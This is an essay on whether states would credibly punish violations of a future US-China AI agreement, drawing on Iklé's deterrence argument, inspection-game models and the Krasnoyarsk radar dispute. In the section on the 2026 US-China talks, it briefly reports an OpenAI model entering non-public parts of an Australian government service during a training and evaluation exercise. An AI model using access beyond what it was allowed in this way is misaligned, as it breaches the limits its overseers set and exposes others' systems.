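# Would a detected violation of an AI treaty bring a credible response?

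## What must follow detection for a treaty to deter cheating

Arms control treaties are agreements in which states accept limits on the weapons they build, test, keep or use. No world government enforces them, so most modern ones provide for verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether the parties (the states bound by the treaty) comply. Inspectors visit factories, satellites photograph missile bases, and seismometers record underground explosions. Verification reassures states that their rivals have disarmed too. It should also discourage cheating, but only if a government considering a violation fears what the other parties will do once they find out. If it expects them to do nothing, it has little to fear from getting caught beyond some embarrassment.

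The American strategist Fred Iklé made this point in a 1961 article, while Washington and Moscow were arguing over how to detect secret nuclear tests. Since then, states have caught or strongly suspected violators of several major treaties, so there is now a record of what happens next. An AI agreement, meaning a treaty or similar deal between states that limits the development or use of advanced AI, would face the same problem, and it may well be worse. The United States and China are best placed to break such an agreement, and they are also the states that others would risk most by punishing. A response that takes years could also arrive after the violator has finished the system that the agreement was meant to prevent.

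### From evidence to punishment

Several steps have to happen between a violation and its punishment, and different people usually carry them out. Somebody has to obtain evidence, such as a photograph, a soil sample or a defector's account. Somebody then has to judge that the activity breaks the treaty and is not an accident, a permitted use or a case the treaty leaves unclear. Under some treaties an international body makes that judgment, and under others each party judges for itself. The next step is attribution, an official finding of who committed the violation. Political leaders then have to decide to respond, and the response has to hurt the violator.

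Suppose two states agree that neither will train an AI model above a certain size. One of them then spots by satellite an undeclared building in the other, giving off about as much heat as a hundred thousand AI chips would. The other state replies that the chips only run existing models for customers, which the agreement allows, and nobody can prove otherwise from outside. If an informer then reveals that the chips are training a forbidden model, the government blames a private company that, it says, acted without its knowledge. Even if intercepted messages show that ministers approved the project, the leaders of the state that found the building may keep quiet, because publishing the messages would expose their source or because they hope to sign a trade deal next month. If they do act, and cut off sales of new chips, the violator can finish its training on the chips it already has.

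Better sensors would have helped only with the early part of that story. They raise the detection probability, the chance that the other parties notice a given violation, and they may make judgment and attribution easier. They do much less to raise the response probability, the chance that a detected violation brings real consequences for the violator. The response probability depends on what the other governments want, fear and are able to do.

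Some violations are harder to attribute than others. A large radar or a missile silo normally belongs to the state whose land it stands on. A gas attack in a civil war has more than one possible perpetrator, and so might a training run on computers rented from a foreign company.

Treaty law supplies only a modest part of the response. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a material breach, roughly, as an unjustified repudiation of a treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. Such a breach can entitle the other parties to suspend or end the treaty, under stricter conditions if the treaty has many parties. An injured party that does so may build whatever it had agreed not to build. This restorative measure returns the injured party to the position it would have had without the treaty. A punitive measure, such as economic sanctions, leaves the violator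 worse off than if it had complied.

A purely restorative measure threatens a loss only to a state that values its partners' restraint. A state that would be happy to see the treaty end loses nothing and keeps any head start it gained by cheating, so deterring it takes a punitive measure. Punitive measures usually harm the punisher too, and holding back for fear of that harm is called self-deterrence. A would-be violator can often foresee this, and the threat then fails before anyone has broken the treaty. A credible response is therefore one that the would-be violator expects to be carried out and to do it harm.

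### What an AI agreement would restrict

Developers train the most capable AI models by passing an enormous body of data through a model and adjusting it as they go. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips working together, which gives an agreement something physical to restrict. It could cap the computation used in any one training run, limit how many advanced chips an owner may gather in one place, or require owners of large clusters to accept monitoring. Some proposals would also restrict certain kinds of research, because better methods let a developer reach the same level of ability with less computation, making a fixed cap less strict over time.

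To check compliance, states could use satellite images, data on electricity use, records of chip sales, inspections, monitoring devices on chips, and informers. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics, and still concluded that states could verify many agreements without speculative technical advances, and some with existing hardware. In one of their schemes for rules on AI in data centres, the parties would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build another data centre, verified by both sides, where computations could check compliance without exposing private data. They think this kind of verification is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. They are much less hopeful about verifying detailed rules for mobile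 devices that use AI in sensitive areas such as weapons.

That result is encouraging but conditional, since much of the equipment would still have to be developed and installed. Even if all of it worked, it would provide only the evidence and perhaps most of the judgment. In the invented case above, it would have disproved the story about serving customers, but the ministers in the other capital would still have worried about their trade deal.

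### US–China talks as of December 2026

No treaty limits advanced AI. The United States and China have a dialogue on AI, a plan for a channel to report incidents, and an understanding between their leaders about military use. Officials have described that understanding only in outline.

China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington that week, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Late on 25 September, the White House published a fact sheet with more modest results. The two countries would hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next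 meeting by November, and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence" or SI, but the Chinese foreign ministry kept calling the forum the China-U.S. AI Dialogue (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

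The channel is more obviously relevant to treaty violations, but its terms lack detail. Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the fact sheet does not define an incident. EconoTimes found that, as of mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what either government should do after an alert. The same article mentions that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. If a similar incident involved a Chinese service, an American official could not tell from the published terms whether to send an alert. Christopher LaRoche, in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* essay that EconoTimes summarised, warned that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical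 event for an attack.

Some people on the Chinese side have considered what should happen when a government fails to report an AI incident. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, discusses the agenda for the November talks between China and the US. It lists common categories of risk first, because talks on more complex rules would make no progress if the two sides could not agree on what a major risk is. It then lists the details of incident reporting: which events to report, how quickly, with what information, and how to deal with a side that does not report as required. That last item is about as close as the public discussion around these talks comes to a penalty for non-compliance. A commentator in touch with people near the negotiations suggested it, and neither government has announced anything like it.

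The US and Chinese governments are some way apart on wider AI rules. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan). On 28 September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that Beijing was ready to keep talking to Washington about AI and called for a global system of AI governance with the United Nations at its centre, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026).

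Reports from November do not establish that officials held the promised AI exchange as a separate session. The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had said beforehand that this meeting would advance the dialogue, and he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. On 17 November EconoTimes reported that the governments had announced no date for a separate session. A week later, after the summit, Caixin published Gilad Abiri's opinion piece *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) with a caption that still described the next dialogue as set for November. The US government may regard the Shenzhen meeting as the promised exchange. If officials did meet separately, neither government appears to have published a result.

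The Shenzhen meeting did produce an understanding on military use of AI. Bessent said on television that the two presidents wanted people involved in every military decision made with AI, and that neither country should let AI start a major military operation on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026, carrying a Reuters report). Trump told NBC that both sides favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not gone into how to define them (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

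So there is very little here that a state could violate. Nothing in the September or November outcomes limits training runs, chips or research. A government that kept quiet about an incident would be ignoring a channel with no published threshold, deadline or penalty. The military understanding looks more like a rule, but the evidence of a breach would be inside a command system that neither country is likely to open to the other. The officials who described it mentioned no way to check compliance and no consequence for a breach. Early arms control also began with hotlines and vague declarations, so these talks may yet lead to something firmer. For now, they cannot show how either government would treat a violator of an AI agreement, so the evidence has to come from older treaties about other weapons.

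### Four questions for each case

Two dates need to be established for each of those older cases. The first is the date of detection, when a treaty partner first had evidence of the violation that its own analysts took seriously. This date is often uncertain, because intelligence files stay closed for decades and suspicion tends to harden gradually. The second is the date on which a government or an international body publicly declared that a violation had occurred. A long gap between the two can mean that the evidence was ambiguous, or that leaders knew enough and preferred not to say so. Only the internal papers, where they exist, can show which explanation is right.

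It also matters what the other parties did in response, and when. A diplomatic protest counts, but for less than a measure that left the violator worse off, and it matters whether that measure was restorative or punitive. Timing is especially important for AI. A response that took five years might have been tolerable for a radar that itself took years to build, but it would be useless against a training run that ends in a few months.

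The last question is whether the violator went back to complying. A state may do so for reasons that have little to do with its treaty partners. Its government may fall, it may run out of money, or it may find that the forbidden weapon is not worth having. A return to compliance supports the deterrence argument only to the extent that the response helped bring it about.

Cases chosen this way are not a fair sample of treaty violations. They omit cheating that nobody noticed, and they omit states that considered cheating but decided against it because they feared the consequences. The second omission matters more here, because it hides the successes of deterrence and makes treaties look weaker than they are. The cases are better evidence of what governments do after they detect a violation, and a state deciding whether to cheat on an AI agreement would have much the same record to judge from.

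## Iklé's argument and the arithmetic of deterrence

Fred Iklé wrote *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) while working at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force. He examined four consequences of detection that might outweigh a violator's gains: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and military measures that go further. In January 1961 he presented the argument to a wider readership in *Foreign Affairs*, as *After Detection—What?*

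Iklé thought the debate over detecting secret nuclear tests dealt with only part of the violator's problem. A government that plans to cheat must work out how to avoid detection, but it can also plan how to deal with the penalty if it is caught. It may hope to talk its rivals out of responding, get around their response, or put up with it.

### What a violator might fear

Iklé did not expect much from world opinion. In *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (2001), the defence analyst Brad Roberts quotes his explanation that world opinion is impotent partly because "memory is so short". Public anger would have to lead quickly to political or military changes that hurt the violator, and Iklé doubted that it would. He saw some use in political and economic sanctions but thought they would affect a cautious violator more than an adventurous one. Sanctions would therefore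 presumably be least effective against the governments most inclined to cheat.

The injured country has its own reasons to hold back, because its leaders usually want other things from the violator. Iklé expected them to protect "long-term policies which seem more promising and important" than punishing a past violation. The hoped-for trade deal in the invented data centre case is one example. Iklé thought international organisations might help governments keep up their resolve, but that a violator could exploit the weaknesses of those organisations too.

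Iklé also argued that political and economic sanctions were unlikely to work without military measures behind them, and he divided military measures into restorative and punitive. Under a test ban, the obvious restorative measure is for the injured party to start testing again. Iklé described the cheater's bet as "heads you lose, tails we're even", because at worst the injured party resumes testing and the cheater breaks even.

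Iklé's punitive measures mostly involved arms spending. He argued that a violation should remove any doubt about the violator's intentions, and that the injured countries should then abandon negotiated restraint and build up their forces against the aggression they now had reason to expect. A government considering a secret test would have to weigh the short-term advantage against the prospect of falling behind militarily for years. The countries making this threat had to be visibly ready for what Iklé called a "double sacrifice", a heavier economic burden for defence and the risk of a more intense military competition.

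That is a lot to ask of the injured country, and Iklé was pessimistic. Its taxpayers have to pay for the build-up whether or not it deters anyone, and he expected people who feared nuclear war to resist any military response. Iklé later directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, from 1973 to 1977, and was a senior Pentagon official for most of the 1980s. He was at the Pentagon in October 1983, when the White House adviser William Clark sent President Reagan a memorandum headed *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements: So What?*

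### A simple model

A little algebra makes the argument more exact. Let G be what a state gains by cheating, measured against complying, which counts as zero. Let p be the detection probability and r the response probability. A response takes the gain away and imposes a further penalty, C. Cheating leads to a response with probability p times r, written pr, and the violator then ends up with −C. Otherwise it keeps G. The expected value of cheating is therefore

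(1 − pr)G − prC

and the threat of a response deters the violator only if this is below zero, which means that

pr > G/(G + C).

If the gain is 1 and the penalty is 2, pr must exceed one third. The first two rows below use those values, and the other two change the penalty.

| Case | p | r | C | pr | pr must exceed | Expected value of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect detection, weak response | 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.33 | +0.40 |
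| Good detection, firmer response | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.36 | 0.33 | −0.08 |
| Harsher penalty, less likely response | 0.9 | 0.15 | 5 | 0.135 | 0.17 | +0.19 |
| Certain response, restorative only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first case, the violator knows its partners will catch it but cheats anyway, because four times out of five they will do nothing. Better sensors cannot help, since p is already at its maximum. In the second case, detection is slightly less likely, but deterrence barely works.

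Better detection also deters more when a response is more likely. With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 2, raising the probability of detection, p, from 0.5 to 1 lowers the expected value of cheating by 0.3 if the probability of a response, r, is 0.2, and by 1.2 if r is 0.8. If rivals doubt a government's will to act and put r at 0.2, better satellites therefore add only a quarter of the deterrence they would add at 0.8.

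The third case shows that a harsher penalty does not always deter cheating. Raising C lowers the threshold but can also make self-deterrence more likely. Here the penalty rises from 2 to 5, the response probability falls from 0.4 to 0.15, and cheating pays again. The size of the fall is invented, and a real one would depend on the countries and the penalty.

The last row shows Iklé's point about restorative measures. When C is zero, the threshold becomes G/G, which is 1, and a product of two probabilities cannot exceed 1. Even if detection and response are both certain, the violator breaks even, and with any doubt about either, it expects to gain. Restoration can still deter a state that values the treaty. If the state would lose half as much from the end of its partners' restraint as it hoped to gain from the violation, C is 0.5 and pr has to exceed two thirds, which is difficult but possible.

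The size of the gain matters just as much. If a state thinks the gain from a violation would be ten times as large as the loss from the penalty, pr has to exceed 0.91 to deter it. Some governments may come to value a lead in advanced AI that highly, and then only a near-certain response or a far heavier penalty would deter them.

### Delay, misjudgement and reputation

The model assumes that a response is immediate and removes the whole gain. Real responses take time, and the violator may keep part of what it gained in the meantime. If it keeps half, deterrence no longer succeeds in the second case in the table, because pr must now exceed 0.4 and is only 0.36. In one model in *Applications of Inspection Games* by Rudolf Avenhaus (2004), the violator's profit grows in proportion to the time before detection. The problems in *Timely inspection and deterrence* have a "critical time", the longest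 inspectors can take to detect illegal activity if the agreement is to meet its purpose. Both deal with delay before detection. Delay between detection and response also gives the violator extra time, and better inspection does not shorten it.

Deterrence also depends on what the violator believes these probabilities are. The violator's partners may be quite determined to respond, with a true r of 0.4, but if its leaders believe r is 0.2, they will cheat, and the partners will have to carry out a punishment that neither side wanted. Leaders who have seen other violators go unpunished have some reason to make this mistake.

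Reputation matters to both the punishing state and the violator. A state that sacrifices a lot to punish one violator may raise r in later cases, which could make the sacrifice worthwhile even if the first violator never returns to compliance. A violator may lose the trust of countries it wants other agreements with, and that loss belongs in C even if nobody imposes a formal penalty.

Some strategists go further and expect exposure itself to provide most of the deterrence. The retired American general Frank McKenzie and a co-author suggested that simply letting Iran know that the United States was watching might be the cheapest and most effective way to deter its covert operations. David Trachtenberg (2023) quotes them in *The Fallacy of "Deterrence by Detection"* to criticise the idea. Exposure can hurt a violator, for instance by ruining an operation that depends on secrecy. But in the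 first case in the table, it would have to reduce the violator's payoff by more than 0.4, or 40 per cent of its expected gain, to make up for the weak response. A covert raid might lose that much value once it became public, but a finished weapon would still work.

Finally, p and r may depend on each other. Better detection can raise the probability of a response, because governments are more willing to act on good evidence than on ambiguous evidence. It can also lower that probability, as one of the formal models below shows.

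### Inspection games and the value of commitment

Iklé's "evident determination" to punish is a kind of commitment, and game theorists have studied how commitment affects cheating using inspection games, which are mathematical models of an inspector with limited resources and an inspected party that may want to break a rule. According to Avenhaus, the first serious attempts at such models date from the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of arms control inspections.

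His simplest example is ticket inspection on Munich's public transport. A passenger compares the fare with the fine multiplied by the chance of meeting an inspector. If the fare were 3 euros and the fine 60, a calculating passenger would buy a ticket as long as inspectors checked slightly more than one passenger in twenty. His arms control model has the same structure. A state gains d from an undetected violation and loses b from a detected one, so it complies if the detection probability exceeds d/(b + d). This is the condition given earlier with r set to 1, which assumes that punishment always follows detection. That is reasonable on a tram, where the inspector collects the fine on the spot, but Iklé's concern was that a detected arms control violation might go unpunished.

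These games do show why commitment matters. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), Bernhard von Stengel considers an inspector who has fewer visits than there are periods in which the other side could cheat. If there are two periods, one visit and one intended violation, and the penalty for being caught equals the gain from a successful violation, his formulas give a probability of one third that the inspector visits in the first period. The state then has no reason to prefer cheating at once to waiting. If it cheats at once, its expected gain is one third of the gain from a successful violation. If it waits, its expected gain is the same, because there is a one-in-three chance that the inspector will have used up the visit and the state can cheat without being caught.

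The state's next move depends on whether the inspector can commit to that schedule. Without commitment, steady compliance in the first period would tempt the inspector to save the visit for later, and the state would then want to cheat. Both sides therefore end up acting at random. If a caught violation is half as bad for the inspector as an uncaught one, the state has a two in three chance of cheating in the first period and a seven in nine chance of attempting a violation overall. With commitment, for example to a random device that both sides can check, the state complies as long as the inspector has a visit left. Its overall chance of attempting a violation falls to one in three, although the inspector visits just as often in the first period.

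This result relies on a commitment to inspect and still treats the penalty as automatic. A similar commitment to punish would be useful, because a state that could bind itself to respond to violations would seldom have to. But ministers decide on sanctions after the violation, when the costs are immediate and it is too late to deter that violator. A treaty can set an inspection schedule in advance much more easily than it can take the decision on sanctions away from ministers.

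*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) addresses the decision to respond more directly. Its model, motivated by cyberattacks, has several potential attackers and one defender, who sees imperfect signs of who attacked and then chooses whether to retaliate. The defender benefits from retaliating against the guilty party and loses by retaliating against an innocent one. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, suspicion shifts towards it and away from the others, who can then attack with less risk.

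Better detection can weaken deterrence when the defender is unsure who attacked. In one example, a defender faces two attackers and retaliates only when at least 75 per cent sure of the culprit. At first the defender misses a third of the first attacker's attacks, but the rest point fairly clearly to that attacker. The first attacker strikes in 80 per cent of its opportunities and the second in half of its own. Then the defender acquires a system that detects every attack by the first attacker, but the newly detected ones look like the work of the second. The defender can no longer be sure enough to punish the second attacker, which therefore attacks more often. That makes the remaining evidence against the first attacker less convincing. In the end both attack at every opportunity and the defender never retaliates.

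Baliga and colleagues find that every attacker attacks less if the defender can commit in advance to a policy of retaliation. The best policy does not always call for more retaliation after every warning, because some warnings become less reliable when attacks are rarer. They also find that giving the defender a milder weapon can weaken deterrence, because an unsure defender is tempted to use it instead of the stronger one. Deterrence may weaken in a similar way when governments can choose between a diplomatic protest and sanctions. However, the model does not cover Iklé's main difficulty, because it assumes that a defender who knows the culprit wants to retaliate. In many treaty cases, the other parties have known who did it and still preferred not to act.

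### When non-compliance is not cheating

All of this assumes a government that weighs up the odds and cheats if they look good. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two American scholars of international law, thought most treaty violations don't happen this way. In *On Compliance* (1993) they argued that states generally try to keep the treaties they sign, because they negotiate treaties to suit their interests, reconsidering every obligation takes effort, and officials feel bound by the rules. When states fall short, it is usually because the wording is ambiguous, they lack money or administrative capacity, or an economy or bureaucracy takes time to change. The Chayeses therefore recommended managing the problem through openness, technical help and procedures for settling disputes. They considered punishment expensive, rare and often irrelevant to the cause of the violation. This became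 known as the managerial view.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance was high and enforcement rare, but suspected this was because states mostly sign treaties that require little of them. They called a treaty deep if it requires states to depart a long way from what they would have done without it. A deeper treaty gives each party more to gain by cheating, so it needs a stronger threat of punishment. In the simple model, with a penalty of 2, pr must exceed 0.09 to deter cheating under a shallow treaty where the gain from cheating is 0.2, but 0.67 under a deep one where the gain is 4. A good record under shallow treaties is therefore weak evidence of how a deep one would fare without enforcement.

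Antonia Chayes returned to Iklé's question in a later essay on verification, *Security in an Age of Anxiety* (2006). She observes that there were few violations of the Cold War agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, despite their "shallow commitments". That is close to what Downs and his co-authors would have predicted. The two governments discussed suspected violations, such as the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, in the Standing Consultative Commission. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, called it "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept". Chayes read its classified minutes and found little cooperation and much finger-pointing in the Reagan years, but still concluded that the continuing dialogue was probably the commission's greatest value.

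Chayes is as doubtful as Iklé that punishment will follow detection, or that it will work. Economic sanctions leak and are hard to sustain, and she doubts that even well-targeted ones would stop leaders determined to build nuclear weapons. No country can threaten invasion often, and the threat may persuade a weaker state that it needs nuclear weapons. So the two schools largely agree that r is low. The managerial school concludes that treaties should rely on something other than punishment, while its critics conclude that deep treaties will fail unless somebody raises r.

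Both explanations would probably apply to an AI agreement. The excuses in the invented data centre case might sometimes be true, and it would then make sense to start with help and clarification. But a cap on the most powerful systems would be a deep commitment for the two countries that lead in building them, since both would otherwise keep building them. A government that has misunderstood a rule has little reason to refuse a site visit once its partners explain the problem, so continued refusal would suggest that help would not solve it.

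### Roberts's reassessment in 2001

Roberts asked whether Iklé's pessimism still held after four decades of practice, and found that much had changed. Iklé had written about one proposed test ban, but the United States had since joined more than thirty arms control measures. Many of these had their own bodies for handling disputes, and the Security Council had become the last resort for the main treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Governments also had more kinds of sanctions and more experience using them. Iklé had ruled out attacking a violator because the likely one was a nuclear superpower, but by 2001 a strike on a weaker country's weapons sites was at least conceivable.

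Other changes had made a response harder to organise. Defensive work on germs is hard to distinguish from offensive work, whereas a nuclear test is a clear-cut event. The United States could no longer respond in kind to some violations, since it had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and was not going to rebuild its arsenal because Russia had cheated. When a treaty had many parties, a violation threatened only some of them. Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's weapons. Many allies had stopped trusting American evidence after the Reagan administration failed to convince them that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using toxic "yellow rain" in Asia. Roberts adds that some governments may have found it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to join the punishment.

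He concluded that the context had changed fundamentally but the problem "hardly at all". Some states still signed treaties intending to cheat, and he could find few cases of restored compliance except after a change of regime, as in Russia. His two main examples of failure were Iraq and North Korea. In Iraq, the Security Council at first strongly supported its weapons inspectors. Then some permanent members began to put the oil trade first, and by early 1998 the Council was too divided to threaten force.

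American policy had also weakened the incentive to comply. Officials in Washington had hinted that sanctions would stay until Saddam Hussein fell, even if inspectors declared Iraq free of banned weapons. A penalty can deter violations or restore compliance only if a state can avoid or end it by complying. An Iraqi leader who took those hints seriously had much less reason to give up anything.

Roberts wrote about Iraq while reports of new weapons work there were still coming in. After the 2003 invasion, it became clear that the UN inspectors had been closer to the truth than American intelligence, and Chayes suggests that the presence of inspectors until 1998 may have contributed to Saddam's decision to get rid of the weapons. If so, one of the two leading failures was partly a success, though nobody could confirm it at the time. This is still weak support for deterrence, because Iraq had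 lost a war and was under sanctions when it disarmed, and few violators start from that position.

One reason for Roberts's limited optimism does not apply to AI. He thought concerted action had become easier because the worst offenders were now isolated states rather than rivals of equal strength. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would again be between strong rivals. Both countries are permanent members of the Security Council, so either could veto any Council sanctions against it.

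## The Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983 to 1989

The United States has dealt with a treaty violation by a rival of equal strength before. In the 1980s the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that broke the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The Soviet Union had a veto in the UN Security Council and thousands of nuclear warheads, yet it eventually agreed to take the radar down. Formerly secret papers from both governments are now public, so we can compare what officials told the other side with what they wrote and said in private.

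### The rule and why the radar broke it

The ABM Treaty banned the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. Each feared that a rival with such a defence might risk a first strike, expecting to stop the victim's surviving missiles. A nationwide defence needs large radars as well as interceptors, and the radars take years to build. The negotiators restricted the radars so that each country would have a long warning if the other began to prepare a defence.

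Both countries also wanted large radars to warn them of an attack, so the treaty could not ban them completely. Article VI(b) allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. From there, a radar can detect incoming missiles but is badly placed to guide interceptors over the interior. A statement agreed alongside the treaty made exceptions for a few other uses, including tracking objects in space.

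*National Security Decision Directive 313*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, gave President Reagan's instructions to the Americans who reviewed the treaty with the Soviets in August 1988. It states that the radar stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory towards a border 4,600 kilometres away. It adds that the radar's angle suited it to watching the horizon for missiles and that the radar filled a major gap in the Soviet warning system.

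William Webster, the director of the CIA, told Reagan's advisers that the Soviets needed to fill the gap and had built inland because the land on the periphery, where the radar should have gone, was "all wasteland". Twenty senators argued that the inland site gave up at least six minutes of warning, which made sense only if the radar was meant to direct interceptors. Webster's deputy, Robert Gates, acknowledged in the press report *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* that intelligence analysts disagreed about how well it could do that. The treaty prohibited the radar on either explanation, but the violation was more dangerous if the senators were right.

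### Discovery and denial

An American satellite photographed the radar's construction site in the summer of 1983, and American officials began raising it privately with Moscow in July. On 5 August the Heritage Foundation, in *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983), complained that the Reagan administration had been "strangely silent" about the radar. Reagan reported the violation to Congress in 1984. This public finding came soon after detection, partly because a thirty-storey building in Siberia was obviously Soviet.

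Moscow answered that the radar would track objects in space, which the treaty allowed. The Americans replied that satellites would seldom pass through its field of view and that other Soviet radars were better suited to this. The radar could not have followed satellites from the main American launch site in California on their first orbit. But the negotiators of 1972 had not agreed on criteria for telling the two kinds of radar apart. In a September 1988 *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*, American negotiators blamed that omission for the Soviet "cover story".

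At least one Soviet official accepted the American reading of the treaty long before his government did. Vitaly Katayev wrote in a reference note of 24 December 1986 that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b), because its antenna faced inward. He added that Moscow had given the Americans numerous explanations about space tracking, which they disputed. The note does not show which leaders read it, but it makes it hard to believe that Moscow honestly misunderstood the rule after 1986.

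In 1987 the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov pointed out to Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's senior arms control advisers, that the radar was not operating. Nitze answered that waiting until it operated would defeat the purpose of the rule, because warning time was already being lost (*Memorandum of Conversation*, Office of the Historian). An AI agreement that restricted the building of large data centres could give a similar early warning, but one that restricted only training runs would give much less.

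The Soviet Union stopped building the radar in October 1987. American officials said the pause was not enough. They wanted the Soviets to demolish the buildings and blow up the foundations.

### The countercharge about Thule and Fylingdales

The Soviet government had its own complaint, about American radars outside American territory. The United States had put a new phased-array radar, which steers its beam electronically, into service at Thule in Greenland and was building another at Fylingdales in England. Six senior Soviet officials, including Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze and the head of the KGB, set out the argument to the party leadership in a paper dated 21 November 1987, *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, which the National Security Archive has published. The United States maintained that it was only modernising radars that had stood at both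 sites before the treaty.

The Soviet complaint about the American radars at Thule and Fylingdales was a better argument than the one about space tracking, since the new radars used quite different technology from the old ones. Moscow also used the complaint to bargain. It proposed that both sides mothball all three radars and drop their claims, and Velikhov suggested to Nitze that they accept all three. Reagan's instructions for the 1988 review ruled out any such trade. General Robert Herres of the Joint Chiefs of Staff still warned that if the United States declared a material breach, the Soviets might dismantle their radar and then put "extreme pressure" on Washington to dismantle Thule and Fylingdales.

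### Protests, reports and the end of SALT II

Such disputes went first to the Standing Consultative Commission, a confidential US–Soviet body that the two governments had set up in 1972 to discuss compliance. It normally met twice a year. With only two members, it could not rule against either one without its consent. By July 1988 the Americans had raised the Krasnoyarsk radar there eight times without a satisfactory answer. They also raised it at meetings of ministers and leaders, and in published reports on Soviet compliance. In 1987 the House of Representatives voted unanimously to support Reagan's finding of a violation, and the Senate did so overwhelmingly.

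Reagan also gave up the limits of SALT II, an agreement signed in 1979 that capped each country's long-range missiles and bombers. The US Senate never approved it, but both governments had said they would respect it, and in June 1985 Reagan announced that he would dismantle a missile submarine to stay within its limits. But in May 1986 he said that the limits would no longer govern American forces. That November the United States exceeded one of them by equipping another bomber with cruise missiles.

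The decision was at most partly a response to the radar. The administration's main complaints were about Soviet compliance with SALT II itself, especially that the Soviets encrypted data from missile tests and tested a second new type of missile when the treaty allowed only one. The decision was a restorative measure, since it freed the United States from limits that it believed Moscow was already breaking. Construction at Krasnoyarsk continued for more than a year afterwards.

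The response most closely tied to the radar was linkage, which meant refusing to sign new agreements until the Soviets removed it. Before the Moscow summit of May 1988, Reagan told officials to make clear that he would sign no strategic arms agreement while the dispute continued, according to an *Editorial Note* by the Office of the Historian. This covered START, a planned treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons by about half, and the parallel talks on defence and space. Linkage did not extend to every arms agreement, since Reagan had signed the INF Treaty on shorter-range missiles in December 1987 while the radar was still standing.

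Linkage was a punishment if Moscow wanted START. It might also have hurt the United States, since Reagan wanted START too and left office without it. But the two sides still disagreed about much of the treaty, so the radar may not have delayed it at all.

### Whether to declare a material breach

By the summer of 1988 the administration had called the radar a violation for four years, and the treaty required a review by October. Officials had to decide whether to call the radar a material breach. Doing so would have asserted a right to suspend all or part of the ABM Treaty, but would not have obliged the United States to suspend it.

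The *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, which Colin Powell sent to Reagan before a meeting on 6 July, presented two options, narrowed from six. Under both, American negotiators would repeat the demand to dismantle the radar and rule out a START agreement until the Soviets had done so. If that failed, Reagan would declare a material breach under the first option and leave open whether to declare one under the second. Under either option, he would announce that he did not intend to respond further for the time being.

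The *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, from the Office of the Historian, record the argument that followed. Frank Carlucci, the defence secretary, wanted to declare a breach and work out a response afterwards. He said verification was "worthless without compliance", and that if Reagan did not act on such a clear case, no later president would. Attorney General Edwin Meese compared the Soviets to a burglar, who has still committed a crime if he climbs in through a window and then back out. William Graham, the White House science adviser, thought the treaty constrained the United States more than the Soviet Union, and that the prospect of unrestricted American research on missile defence would scare Moscow into removing the radar.

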